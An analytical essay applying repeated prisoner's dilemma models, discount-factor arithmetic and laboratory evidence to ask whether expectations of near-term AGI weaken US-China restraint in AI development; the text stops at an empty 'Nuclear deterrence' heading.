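# Short AGI Timelines and the Prospects for Restraint between the United States and China

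## What does it mean to say that a belief about AGI shortens a state's horizon?

Many people in the American AI industry, and some in government, expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. By AGI they mean roughly AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology who moved to Stanford in 2025, wrote in his *2025 letter* that talk of superintelligence in San Francisco makes thinking "obsessively short term". People lose interest in the problems of the next five or ten years because they assume that superintelligence will have changed everything by then.

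Wang was mostly describing engineers and investors, but one of his examples is about policy in Washington. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors. An obvious objection is that such controls push Chinese companies to develop substitutes, so the United States later loses leverage. Wang observed that this objection hardly matters to anyone who thinks a lasting victory is within reach, since they expect somebody to win the contest "in years, not decades". They would therefore disregard a loss of leverage that came in 2035.

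A state's strategic horizon is how far ahead the people who decide for it consider consequences. A belief about AGI shortens that horizon when it leads them to give less weight to later consequences. Wang wrote that the controls make sense if policymakers believe in such a victory, but he named no official who reasoned that way. The controls would also make sense to an official who only wanted to keep good chips out of Chinese weapons.

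The horizon matters because the United States and China might do better if both hold back than if both race, and holding back depends on each caring what the other will do next.

### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Definitions of AGI vary, and so do standards for saying that it has arrived. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human. *'AI is like fake news'*, in Business Today, gives the common textbook order, from today's single-task systems to human-equivalent AGI to superintelligence.

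In Washington, "superintelligence" now has a second use. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the order gives the new term the meaning that the old one already had in US law. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that this could cause confusion, because scientists use the word for machines that beat humans at every conceivable task. In September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council, confirming the same agreement, announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). An American official who talks about SI may therefore mean ordinary AI, such as a customer-service chatbot, so the term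 alone is no evidence that the official expects superintelligence soon, or ever.

A timeline is a person's or organisation's estimate of when AGI will arrive. People often state it as a single year, which others then repeat without the uncertainty behind it. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario by five writers on AI safety in which superintelligence appears in 2027. As Wang noted, the writers' own median forecast was later than 2027 from the start, and six months after publication they said their timelines were getting longer. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving, so half of the probability lies beyond it.

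A single year also hides how the probability is spread. Take two invented forecasters writing at the end of 2026, both with a median of 2031. Forecaster A thinks AGI will almost certainly arrive in the early 2030s and gives it a 2 per cent chance of arriving in 2027. Forecaster B thinks present methods are either close to producing AGI or will never produce it, and gives 20 per cent to 2027 alone and a large share to the second half of the century. A government deciding whether to keep a promise through 2027 should care about the chance that AGI arrives during that year, and B's estimate of that chance is ten times A's. A timeline is therefore best given as a set of probabilities by date. "Short" will mean a median within about five years.

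### The game

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model for two rivals who would both gain if both held back, but who are each tempted not to. The political scientist Robert Axelrod based *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) on it, and his illustrative numbers can also serve for the United States and China. Each country either restrains its AI programme or races. In each cell, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

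| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the temptation payoff, T, for racing while the other side holds back. Mutual restraint brings each side the reward, R, of 3, and mutual racing brings the punishment, P, of 1. The 0 is S, Axelrod's "sucker's payoff", for holding back alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T is above R, R above P, and P above S. R must also exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The numbers are not amounts of dollars or lives. Axelrod also stressed that the two players' payoffs need not be equal, or even comparable, so the model can still apply if Washington and Beijing want quite different things from AI, as they may. But a government that feared an uncontrolled AI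 more than it feared its rival might not rank racing alone above mutual restraint, and then the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the United States and China each choose once whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

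Repetition can change this, because a choice made now can affect what the other side does later. Suppose each country follows Axelrod's "tit for tat", holding back at first and then doing whatever the other did in the previous round. A country that breaks the truce gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3). If the two then settle into racing, it loses 2 points in every round that follows (1 instead of 3). Whether breaking the truce benefits the country overall depends on how much those later rounds count.

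Axelrod called the influence of later dealings on present behaviour the shadow of the future. He gave two reasons why the future counts for less than the present: people value a payoff less the longer they must wait for it, and the players may never meet again. He combined both in a single number between 0 and 1, the weight of the next round relative to this one. He wrote it as w; economists usually call it the discount factor and write δ. For the payoffs in the table, a weight of 0.9 makes the later losses from cheating add up to 18 points, against an immediate gain of 2. If the weight is low enough, the later losses add up to less than 2, and cheating gives the higher total.

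None of this requires goodwill. Axelrod's most striking case is the trench warfare of the First World War. Front-line soldiers on both sides often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the men opposite did the same, even though their high commands had ordered otherwise. This worked because the same small units faced each other for long periods. In mobile fighting, a unit met a different enemy each time, so sparing one enemy did not lead the next to show restraint. A soldier in the trenches who expected the battalion opposite to leave the next day would likewise have had little reason to hold his fire.

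The belief that AGI is near shortens a state's horizon for the second of Axelrod's reasons, the chance that the players will not meet again. If AGI's arrival settles the rivalry between the United States and China for good, each round might be the last in which either state's response matters to the other.

A state has less reason for restraint if it expects AGI on a fixed date than if it spreads its probabilities over many years. Restraint breaks down in a game of known length. Neither side has a reason to hold back in the final round, since there is no later round to protect. Both sides can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. Reciprocity can work, as Axelrod (2000) put it, because the players do not know when the game will end. A government that felt sure AGI would arrive in January 2029 and end the rivalry that month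 would be in a game with a known last round. A government that spreads its probabilities over many years is in a game that could end at any time, which reduces the weight of future rounds, but not to zero.

### What the two countries could hold back from

Restraint means holding back the development or use of AI on condition that the rival does the same. The two governments now have a modest example. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, and that AI should not act autonomously in such operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general, reporting that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure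 that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

This pledge limits how the two countries use AI but not how fast they build it. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The two governments have no agreement to restrain development, which would go much further. They could agree, for instance, that neither country's laboratories will train a model above a certain size until both have tested the previous generation for dangerous abilities.

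Some of what the United States and China have agreed is useful but doesn't restrain either country. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither country gives anything up by using the channel, so neither has much to gain by cheating.

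Within a country, the state can solve problems like the one in the table by, in effect, changing the payoffs. Axelrod gives the example of taxes. Each citizen would rather not pay, but everyone is better off if all do, so the state makes evasion unattractive by threatening jail. Nobody can do this to the United States and China. Both hold a veto in the United Nations Security Council, the one body that can order sanctions or force against a state, and neither would let a foreign court inspect its military software. If either country breaks an agreement, the only penalty is that the other stops keeping it too.

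A penalty of this kind deters only if somebody notices the breach. Axelrod recalled that the difficulty of telling underground explosions from earthquakes had long hindered a ban on all nuclear tests. The Shenzhen pledge has a similar weakness, because an air strike that an officer approved looks exactly the same from the other side of the strait as one that software launched by itself.

### Four claims

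Debates about China usually treat these steps as one. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, summarizes the reasoning he finds in Washington: the United States is in a decisive race for AGI, the winner gains a permanent advantage, and so the only rational course is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips and technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* separates this view into three ideas that spread through US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent ("short timelines"), that it would arrive suddenly ("fast takeoffs"), and that the first to get it would dominate permanently ("decisive strategic advantage"). Only the first is about when AGI will arrive. Someone can expect AGI in 2029 and also expect it to spread slowly, with several countries getting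 it at about the same time.

The argument from short timelines to a race can be split further, into four claims:

1. People who decide policy in Washington or Beijing hold short timelines.
2. Holding them lowers the weight that these people give to later dealings with the rival.
3. The weight falls so far that reciprocity stops working.
4. The belief helps to cause the race that it predicts.

Each can be true without the next. An official may expect AGI by 2030 and still care a good deal about China's behaviour in 2035 because he thinks the rivalry will continue after AGI. Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow close behind American ones. Or the official may sincerely expect AGI soon without it having much effect on what he does. By late November 2026, Trump had met Xi three times that year and was due to meet him again in Miami in December, with tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods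 still to settle. Leaders who expect to keep dealing with each other behave this way. This is equally consistent with an administration that lacks short timelines and one that has them but does not act on them.

Reciprocity can also survive a fall in the weight of the future. In the table, a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the later loss from cheating from 18 points to a little under 5, still more than the 2 points gained by cheating. The weight applies to each round, and a round need not last a year. Axelrod pointed out that players who care little about distant payoffs can make up for it by dealing with each other more often, so that the next move comes sooner. Two governments that check on each other every month have about sixty rounds before an AGI that both expect in five years.

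Reciprocity could fail even if the belief caused no race. The two countries might be unable to detect each other's cheating, or they might race for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as export markets, military planning over Taiwan, or commercial competition between American and Chinese companies. To show that the belief contributed, one would have to find decisions that would have been different without it. The chip controls of 2022 are a candidate only if the officials who wrote them thought as Wang supposes.

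The claim that a belief in short timelines causes a race also does not depend on the forecast being right. If Washington speeds up because it expects AGI in 2029, and Beijing speeds up because Washington has, the two are racing whether or not AGI arrives that year.

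## How does an expected arrival date act like a discount rate?

Reciprocity between the United States and China depends on δ, the weight each country gives to the next round. A country's expected arrival date for AGI implies a value for δ, so we can calculate how soon it must expect AGI, and how slow the response to cheating must be, for restraint to stop making sense.

### Where cheating starts to pay

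Suppose each country plays the strategy game theorists call Grim, racing forever once the other has raced. This is the harshest response to a breach that the game allows. Tit for tat is milder, since a country playing it goes back to restraint as soon as the other does. If the threat of permanent racing can't deter cheating, no milder threat can, so Grim gives the lowest δ at which mutual restraint can last.

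A country that keeps the truce receives R in every round. Each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, so the total is R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A country that cheats receives T once and P in every later round, a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the truce is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a T of 5, an R of 3 and a P of 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

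The same condition can be stated in expected rounds. Cheating gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so it is worthwhile only if the cheat expects less than one further round in which the other side can still hurt it. When δ is exactly 0.5, the expected number of further rounds is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which equals 1.

The formula leaves out S, the payoff for holding back alone, because it assumes the other side is keeping the truce. A country that doubts this needs a higher δ to hold back.

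### Impatience, or doubt that there will be a next round

Axelrod gives two reasons for discounting the future, impatience and the chance that the game ends, and their effects multiply. If impatience alone would give next year a weight of 0.95, and the government sees a 79 per cent chance that the game lasts until then, δ is 0.95 × 0.79, or 0.75.

An official who expects AGI soon may be thinking very hard about the long term and may believe that the next three years will decide it, so a short timeline need not make him impatient. Urging him to be more patient would not address that belief, but evidence that AI progress was slowing might change his mind.

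The timeline also matters only if retaliation would lose its force once AGI had arrived. China might still be able to hurt the United States afterwards by withholding minerals or building more missiles. Suppose an official sees a 21 per cent chance of AGI within a year but gives even odds that the rivalry would then continue much as before. The chance that the game ends that year is about 10 per cent, so the weight on next year is 0.90 instead of 0.79.

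### From a timeline to a discount factor

The following arithmetic uses invented payoffs for illustration. It assumes the extreme case in which AGI's arrival immediately ends the rivalry, and it ignores impatience.

Suppose the chance of AGI arriving in the next month stays the same for as long as it has not arrived. The median arrival time, M, then works like a half-life. The chance that AGI has not yet arrived is 1/2 after M years, 1/4 after 2M years, and 2^(−L/M) after L years.

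L here is the response time, the time a state needs to detect cheating and answer it. If a Chinese laboratory secretly trained a forbidden model in January, American intelligence found out in the summer, and American laboratories needed until the following January to respond in kind, L would be one year. The response time is the natural length for a round, because a cheat enjoys the temptation payoff until the other side answers. A longer round raises the gain from cheating and the later losses in the same proportion, so the threshold stays where it was. This gives

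δ = 2^(−L/M).

The arrival chance, h, is what remains, 1 − δ. It is the probability that AGI arrives before the victim can respond.

| Median arrival time (M) | Response time (L) | Arrival chance (h) | Discount factor (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 year | 3% | 0.97 |
| 3 years | 1 year | 21% | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 2 years | 37% | 0.63 |
| 3 years | 4 years | 60% | 0.40 |

Economists often express a discount factor as an annual interest rate. A median forecast of AGI in 20 years has the same effect as a rate of about 3.5 per cent, which is close to what governments use to judge a new railway or dam. A three-year median has the effect of a 26 per cent rate. In Wang's example, the 2022 chip controls might lead to a loss of leverage in 2035. That loss, thirteen years away, keeps 64 per cent of its weight for someone with a 20-year median and 5 per cent for someone with a three-year median.

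Restraint is easier to sustain than this example suggests, because a government can punish a broken truce in less than thirteen years. With the threshold at 0.5, reciprocity fails only when the response time is longer than the median arrival time. A government that expects AGI in three years and can answer cheating in one has a δ of 0.79, well above the threshold. Its δ would still be above 0.5 if it needed two years, and falls below only in the table's last row, where it needs four years to respond and AGI probably comes first.

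This result depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose racing while the other side holds back is worth 11 instead of 5. (To keep the game a standard prisoner's dilemma, S must also fall, say to −6, or the two countries would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both holding back. The threshold does not depend on S.) The threshold is then (11 − 3)/(11 − 1), or 0.8. A government with a three-year median would have to answer cheating within about eleven and a half months. With a 20-year median, it could take more than six years.

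Nobody has measured either government's payoffs, so the 5 and the 11 are guesses. Someone who expects AGI soon is likely to favour the higher number, since being ahead when AGI arrives could be worth far more than an ordinary lead. This effect would be in addition to the fall in δ. The formula also assumes that racing doesn't make AGI arrive sooner, even though racing means speeding up AI development.

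### A fixed date

A fixed date is much worse for restraint than a low δ. Suppose both governments are certain that AGI will arrive on 1 January 2032 and end their rivalry that day, and they check on each other every month. About sixty rounds remain, far more than the single further round that the threshold requires. Restraint still fails because, as in any game of known length, both can reason back from the last round to the present, which game theorists call backward induction. If the end date were uncertain, governments expecting only four more rounds could keep a truce.

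Restraint can unravel even when the two governments are unsure when the game will end. If both agree that AGI might come in any year but will certainly have come by the end of 2035, then 2035 is the last possible round, and restraint unravels backward from there.

But this reasoning works only if each player knows the date, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that even a very small departure from this condition makes cooperation possible. Washington and Beijing are far from meeting the condition, since even American forecasters disagree on the year and neither government has told the other what it expects.

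Restraint can also last for a while when the date is common knowledge, if each player is unsure what kind of player the other is. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how. Suppose two months remain, the truce has held so far, and Washington sees some chance that Beijing is committed to tit for tat regardless of the date. If Beijing is not committed, it will race in both months. Washington will certainly race in the last month, so it only has to decide what to do in the current one.

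If Beijing is committed, Washington gets 3 and then 5 by holding back now, a total of 8, and 5 and then 1 by racing now, a total of 6. If Beijing is uncommitted, Washington gets 0 and then 1 by holding back, a total of 1, and 1 and then 1 by racing, a total of 2. Holding back gives the better average if Washington thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Beijing is committed.

When AGI is further away, a Beijing that is not committed to restraint has a reason to act as if it were. Racing would reveal its lack of commitment and end American restraint, while pretending lets it benefit from the truce for longer. Both sides may therefore hold back for a long time, each protecting a reputation for commitment that it may not deserve, and the truce breaks down only as the expected date approaches. This is not very reassuring for anyone who fears AI development itself, because restraint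 would probably matter most in the final months before AGI.

### When the odds rise

If the chance of arrival is constant, a forecaster with a three-year median who sees no AGI for a year still has a three-year median. Real forecasts usually have low odds for the coming months, higher odds in some later years, and a long tail. The two invented forecasters share a median of 2031, but one gives AGI a 2 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and the other gives it 20 per cent. The formula, applied to a median about four and a half years away, gives 14 per cent, which matches neither forecast.

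When the odds of AGI arriving change from year to year, a single δ can't describe them. A truce can last if, in every year it reaches, both sides expect enough further rounds for the losses from retaliation to outweigh the gain from cheating. With the original payoffs, they need to expect at least one further round.

Suppose both governments need a year to respond and share the following forecast. If AGI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving is 10 per cent in 2027, 20 per cent in 2028, 40 per cent in 2029, and 80 per cent in 2030 and each year after that. In 2030 they expect, on average, only a quarter of a further round, so no truce can hold from then on. Both can foresee this in 2029. Since they will race in 2030 anyway, the threat of racing deters neither of them, and the truce fails in 2029 too. The same reasoning makes it fail in 2028 and then in 2027, even though the 90 per cent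 chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027 gives the following year a weight of 0.9.

Now suppose the odds are the same up to 2030, but both governments would conclude that present methods had failed if AGI had not arrived by the end of that year. They would then put its chance of arriving at only 5 per cent a year. In 2030 there is an 80 per cent chance that the game is about to end. But if it continues, it should last about twenty more rounds, so the expected number of further rounds is a fifth of twenty, or four. Cheating in 2030 would gain 2 points but lose an expected 8, so the truce can hold in every year, including 2030, the most dangerous one.

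Restraint can therefore depend more on what a government would believe after a missed forecast than on how likely it thinks AGI is by the forecast date. Someone who thinks AGI must come soon after 2030, if not before, has no later period to protect. Someone who thinks the current approach will either work by 2030 or stall has a good reason to avoid wrecking relations with the other side in the meantime.

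### In the laboratory

Economists have tested parts of this theory on people playing for money. The clearest experiment here is in Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, published in the American Economic Review in 2005. In it, 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas against each other anonymously on computers. No two students met in more than one match, and he paired them so that a student's choices could not affect how later opponents behaved. The students earned about 19 dollars each for roughly an hour.

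In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match went on. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, depending on the treatment. In the other half, the matches had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, which everyone knew. Dal Bó chose these lengths to equal the number of rounds a student could expect at the start of a match with the die.

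The die corresponds closely to a short timeline. The students were paid at the end of the session, so impatience played almost no part and δ was the chance that the game continued. If a government needs a year to respond and its median arrival time is about two years and five months, the formula gives a δ of three-quarters. If the median arrival time equals the response time, δ is one half.

Cooperation rose with the chance of another round, from 9 per cent of choices in one-round matches, to 27 per cent when the chance was one half, to about 38 per cent when it was three quarters. These figures leave out the first three matches in each treatment, when the students were still learning. Knowing when a match would end also affected cooperation, as the percentage of students cooperating in each round shows.

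| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters chance of another round | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

In the final round of the four-round matches, the students cooperated about as rarely as in one-round matches. Fewer of them cooperated even in the first round, which suggests that they anticipated the end. But a third still cooperated in the first round, although backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round.

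Dal Bó also tested the threshold itself by having students play with two sets of payoffs, each with a one-half chance of another round. The formula (T − R)/(T − P) gives a threshold of about 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second, so mutual cooperation was possible in equilibrium only with the second. Both students cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second.

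Other experiments support his main finding but suggest that the threshold is less clear-cut. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and over 157,000 choices. In their seventh game, 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round where the theory allows lasting cooperation, against 14 per cent where it does not. Even above the threshold, many groups mostly raced. Cooperation was common only when δ was well above the threshold, or when a subject who cooperated alone lost little by it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a subject who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or not needs a δ of 0.6, rather than the 0.5 the formula requires. For a government with a three-year median, this cuts the longest tolerable response time from three years to a little over two.

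Subjects responded more strongly to the chance of another round as they gained experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how much cooperation would increase if that chance rose from about 10 to about 90 per cent. In subjects' first game, cooperation went up from 49 to 62 per cent. By the fifteenth game, it went up from 20 to 81 per cent. Subjects learned what a long or short future meant by playing many games, each with a new opponent.

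Subjects do seem to use strategies like those in the theory. In 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette compare strategies, most subjects always raced, played Grim or played tit for tat. But few subjects work out the best reply as a theorist would. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had subjects play a computer and told them that it played Grim, so that they had no doubt about their opponent's strategy. Only 1 to 3 per cent behaved exactly as the theory prescribes across all their games, and 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time.

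The evidence on fixed end dates is more mixed. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues and found that it predicted behaviour well. Cooperation typically collapses towards the end of such games. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the payoffs and length of a game strongly affect how people play at the start. Neither should matter if everyone reasons backwards from the end. They judged that more than half a century of experiments had not settled whether cooperation declines as players gain experience.

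Computer simulations produce similar results. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated games of fixed length and found that uncooperative strategies always won in the end, but partial cooperation could flourish for long stretches first. He also argued that cooperation did so well in Axelrod's simulation partly because of which strategies were included.

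### What students can show about governments

Experiments with students are good evidence that the mechanism exists. Dal Bó controlled the chance of another round, so he could be confident that changing it caused the change in cooperation. Historical cases don't isolate the cause as well. If Washington abandoned a truce with China after its officials came to expect AGI in 2029, a historian would also have to consider Taiwan, trade, the next election and a new president as possible causes.

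The numbers from Dal Bó's experiments do not apply to governments. The students risked cents and saw each other's choices as soon as a round ended, whereas a government may need months or years to learn what the other side did, and may never be sure. The students also knew the odds of the die, while even the people building AGI disagree about how likely it is.

Most importantly, the United States and China get no practice. They are in their first game, and changing the chance of another round affected students least in their first game. This could mean that a short timeline would damage restraint less than the formula suggests, or that governments, like beginners, would not see how much a long future is worth. The experiments don't show which interpretation is right.

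The experiments also leave out a rising chance of arrival, because none of the treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled changed the odds of another round during a game. The argument about forecasts that peak and then fall therefore rests on theory alone. The students could not end the game sooner by racing, whereas governments can perhaps hasten the arrival of AGI.

### How far ahead governments look

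Political scientists have long assumed that some states look further ahead than others, but Streich and Levy (2007) argued in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice* that the field had paid little attention to how actors trade present against future payoffs, beyond borrowing the standard exponential model from economics. In that model, each further year of waiting reduces a payoff's value by the same proportion, just as a constant annual chance of AGI arriving does. They also described ways people's behaviour departs from the model.

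People often depart from a constant discount rate by minding a delay from today to next year much more than a delay from the tenth year to the eleventh. A forecast of AGI that peaks in 2030 has almost the opposite effect, because it barely changes the weight on next year but cuts the weights steeply around 2030. "Short horizon" can describe both an impatient official and one with this forecast, but an agreement that brings benefits within a year would appeal to the official with the forecast and might put off the one who is merely impatient.

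A time horizon may also affect which policies a government considers. Dvir (2021), in a dissertation on decisions in international conflict, argued that people with short time horizons evaluate fewer and less varied options than people with long ones. If Dvir is right, an official who expects AGI soon may never compare restraint with racing, and it would then make no difference that δ is still above the threshold.

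The political scientist David Edelstein has done the most to apply this idea to the history of great powers, and his findings seem at first to point the other way. His 2017 book *Over the Horizon* argues that leaders tend to put off dealing with long-term threats and prefer to profit from cooperation in the meantime, so a short horizon can make a state more cooperative. In a 2017 post for the blog Page 99 Test, he described one of his cases, Britain in the 1920s, which had to decide whether to constrain Germany at once or put it off. Preoccupied with its immediate economic troubles, Britain did not address the long-term threat, and the two countries cooperated more than one would have expected. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, which discusses the book, points out that American policy towards China in the early 2000s fits the same pattern. The United States traded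 with a country that might become a dangerous rival because the gains were immediate and the danger was distant.

In the repeated game, a state with a short horizon disregards future retaliation and so has less reason to cooperate, whereas in Edelstein's cases it disregards a distant threat and so has less reason to confront its rival. Belief that AGI is near weakens restraint in both ways, because the danger from China can no longer be left for later, and much of China's possible retaliation falls beyond Washington's horizon. A president who expects no AGI and thinks mainly about the next trade deal may therefore find it easier to get along with Beijing than an adviser who thinks almost entirely about the future.

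## Does the rivalry end when AGI arrives?

Many people who expect AGI soon also expect the country that gets it first to gain a large and lasting advantage. The discount factor δ reflects only when AGI is expected to arrive. The game ends when it does, and neither country gets a prize for being ahead. If the game includes such a prize, a truce that would otherwise hold despite short timelines can fail.

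### The value of a secret lead

The game needs two more quantities. G, the head-start gain, is the extra value to a country of being secretly ahead when AGI arrives. D is the loss each country suffers if AGI arrives while both are openly racing, perhaps because both have skipped safety tests. If AGI arrives during a truce, neither country gains or loses. A round still lasts one response time, L, and h is still the chance that AGI arrives during a round.

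Since δ is 1 − h, a country that keeps the truce can expect R/h in total. A country that cheats gets T in the first round, plus G if AGI arrives during that round, which happens with chance h. Otherwise the other country finds out, and both race from then on. In an open race a country gets P in every round and loses D when AGI arrives, so it can expect P/h − D. Keeping the truce is at least as good as cheating when

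R/h ≥ T + hG + (1 − h)(P/h − D)

and rearranging gives

(1 − h)[(R − P)/h + D] ≥ (T − R) + hG.

The left side is what a country that cheats can expect to lose after the other finds out, and the right side is what it can expect to gain before then. When G and D are zero, the condition reduces to the earlier threshold for δ. A larger D makes the truce easier to keep because it makes an open race worse.

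If D is zero and the invented payoffs remain 5, 3 and 1, the condition gives the largest prize at which reciprocity can still be sustained.

| Median arrival time (M) | Response time (L) | Arrival chance (h) | Largest G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 year | 3% | about 1,600 |
| 3 years | 1 year | 21% | about 28 |
| 3 years | 2 years | 37% | about 3.8 |

These are points per round, and a round in the last row lasts two years. In the one-year points used for the other rows, the last row's limit is about 7.6.

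In the middle row, a government with a three-year median and a one-year response time gains 2 points immediately by cheating and can expect to lose 7.7 after it is discovered, so the short wait for AGI does not break the truce on its own. But the government also has a 21 per cent chance of collecting the prize while its cheating is hidden, which makes cheating worthwhile if the prize is worth more than about 28 points (the net loss of 5.7 divided by 0.21, before rounding). With a 20-year median, the expected later losses rise to 57 points and the chance of collecting the prize falls to 3 per cent. A short timeline therefore leaves fewer rounds for retaliation and also makes it likelier that AGI arrives before the cheating is discovered.

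Suppose the winner gets 5 points a year instead of 3 for fifty years after AGI arrives, which makes the prize, G, equal to 100. With no prize, a government that can answer cheating within a year could keep a truce as long as its median AGI timeline was above one year. With a prize of 100, it would need a median of more than five years, and with a prize of 1,000, more than about sixteen.

The condition rests on the same assumptions as the earlier threshold, plus the assumption that neither country expects to be ahead once the race is open. The most doubtful assumption is still that racing does not change h. If a secret programme raised the chance that AGI arrived before anyone noticed, a truce would hold only for prizes smaller than those in the table.

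### The case that a lead would be decisive

How large G is depends on what a country could do with a lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Wang, Bostrom meant an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Wang describes two ways people in Silicon Valley imagine gaining such an advantage. A superintelligence might cripple the rival's military command systems with cyberattacks, or it might keep improving itself until no rival could catch up scientifically. Some of them think an AI past a certain threshold would need only weeks or hours to become a superintelligence.

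Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known military version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems good enough to do AI research build better successors, which do the research faster still. The leading country soon has billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner also expects robots to automate factory work, so the leader could build the new weapons in enormous numbers.

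Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that such a lead would be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons that were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, because a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones.

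He extends the claim to nuclear weapons, arguing that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

Aschenbrenner's view of treaties is consistent with a large G. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overpowered the other through a secret crash programme. He argues that an agreement to restrain AI would be unstable because a country that broke it could gain everything within months. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would then have no better option, so the deal would not depend on reciprocity.

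The Gulf War is weaker evidence than the casualty figures suggest. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it could not threaten the coalition with ruin even when it was losing. The coalition also won with weapons its armies already had and knew how to use, whereas a laboratory with a superintelligence would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner accepts that unforeseen frictions could cause delays, but he thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would overcome them within years.

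### Fast followers

A lead also has to last long enough to use. Wang doubts it would, because Chinese laboratories stay close behind and many release their models for anyone to download. He points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons either. Graylin notes that the monopoly lasted only four years and argues that software is much harder to guard than fissile material.

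American policymakers did not turn their four-year nuclear monopoly into lasting domination. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that getting the bomb first plainly mattered in 1945, during a world war, but that it is less clear whether coming second, third or fourth made much difference during the Cold War. In his view, AI is a race only if it turns out to be more important than nuclear weapons, or if the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

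Wang's second objection is that the rivalry has no end point. He would rather ask which country will "win the AI future", meaning spread AI through society as well as build good models. Electricity matters for that, and China's generating capacity rose from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times America's in 2024. A country that is behind when AGI arrives could still pull ahead later.

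This doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner. Wang makes an exception for an advantage that is decisive immediately, and a rival six months behind would be no safer than one ten years behind if the leader could disarm it within three months. But Aschenbrenner's worries also give a reason to doubt that G is large. He thinks China could steal the algorithms, or the finished AI, from poorly protected American laboratories and start its own intelligence explosion. If that is right, an American head start may help little until the laboratories are much more secure.

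### Nuclear deterrence

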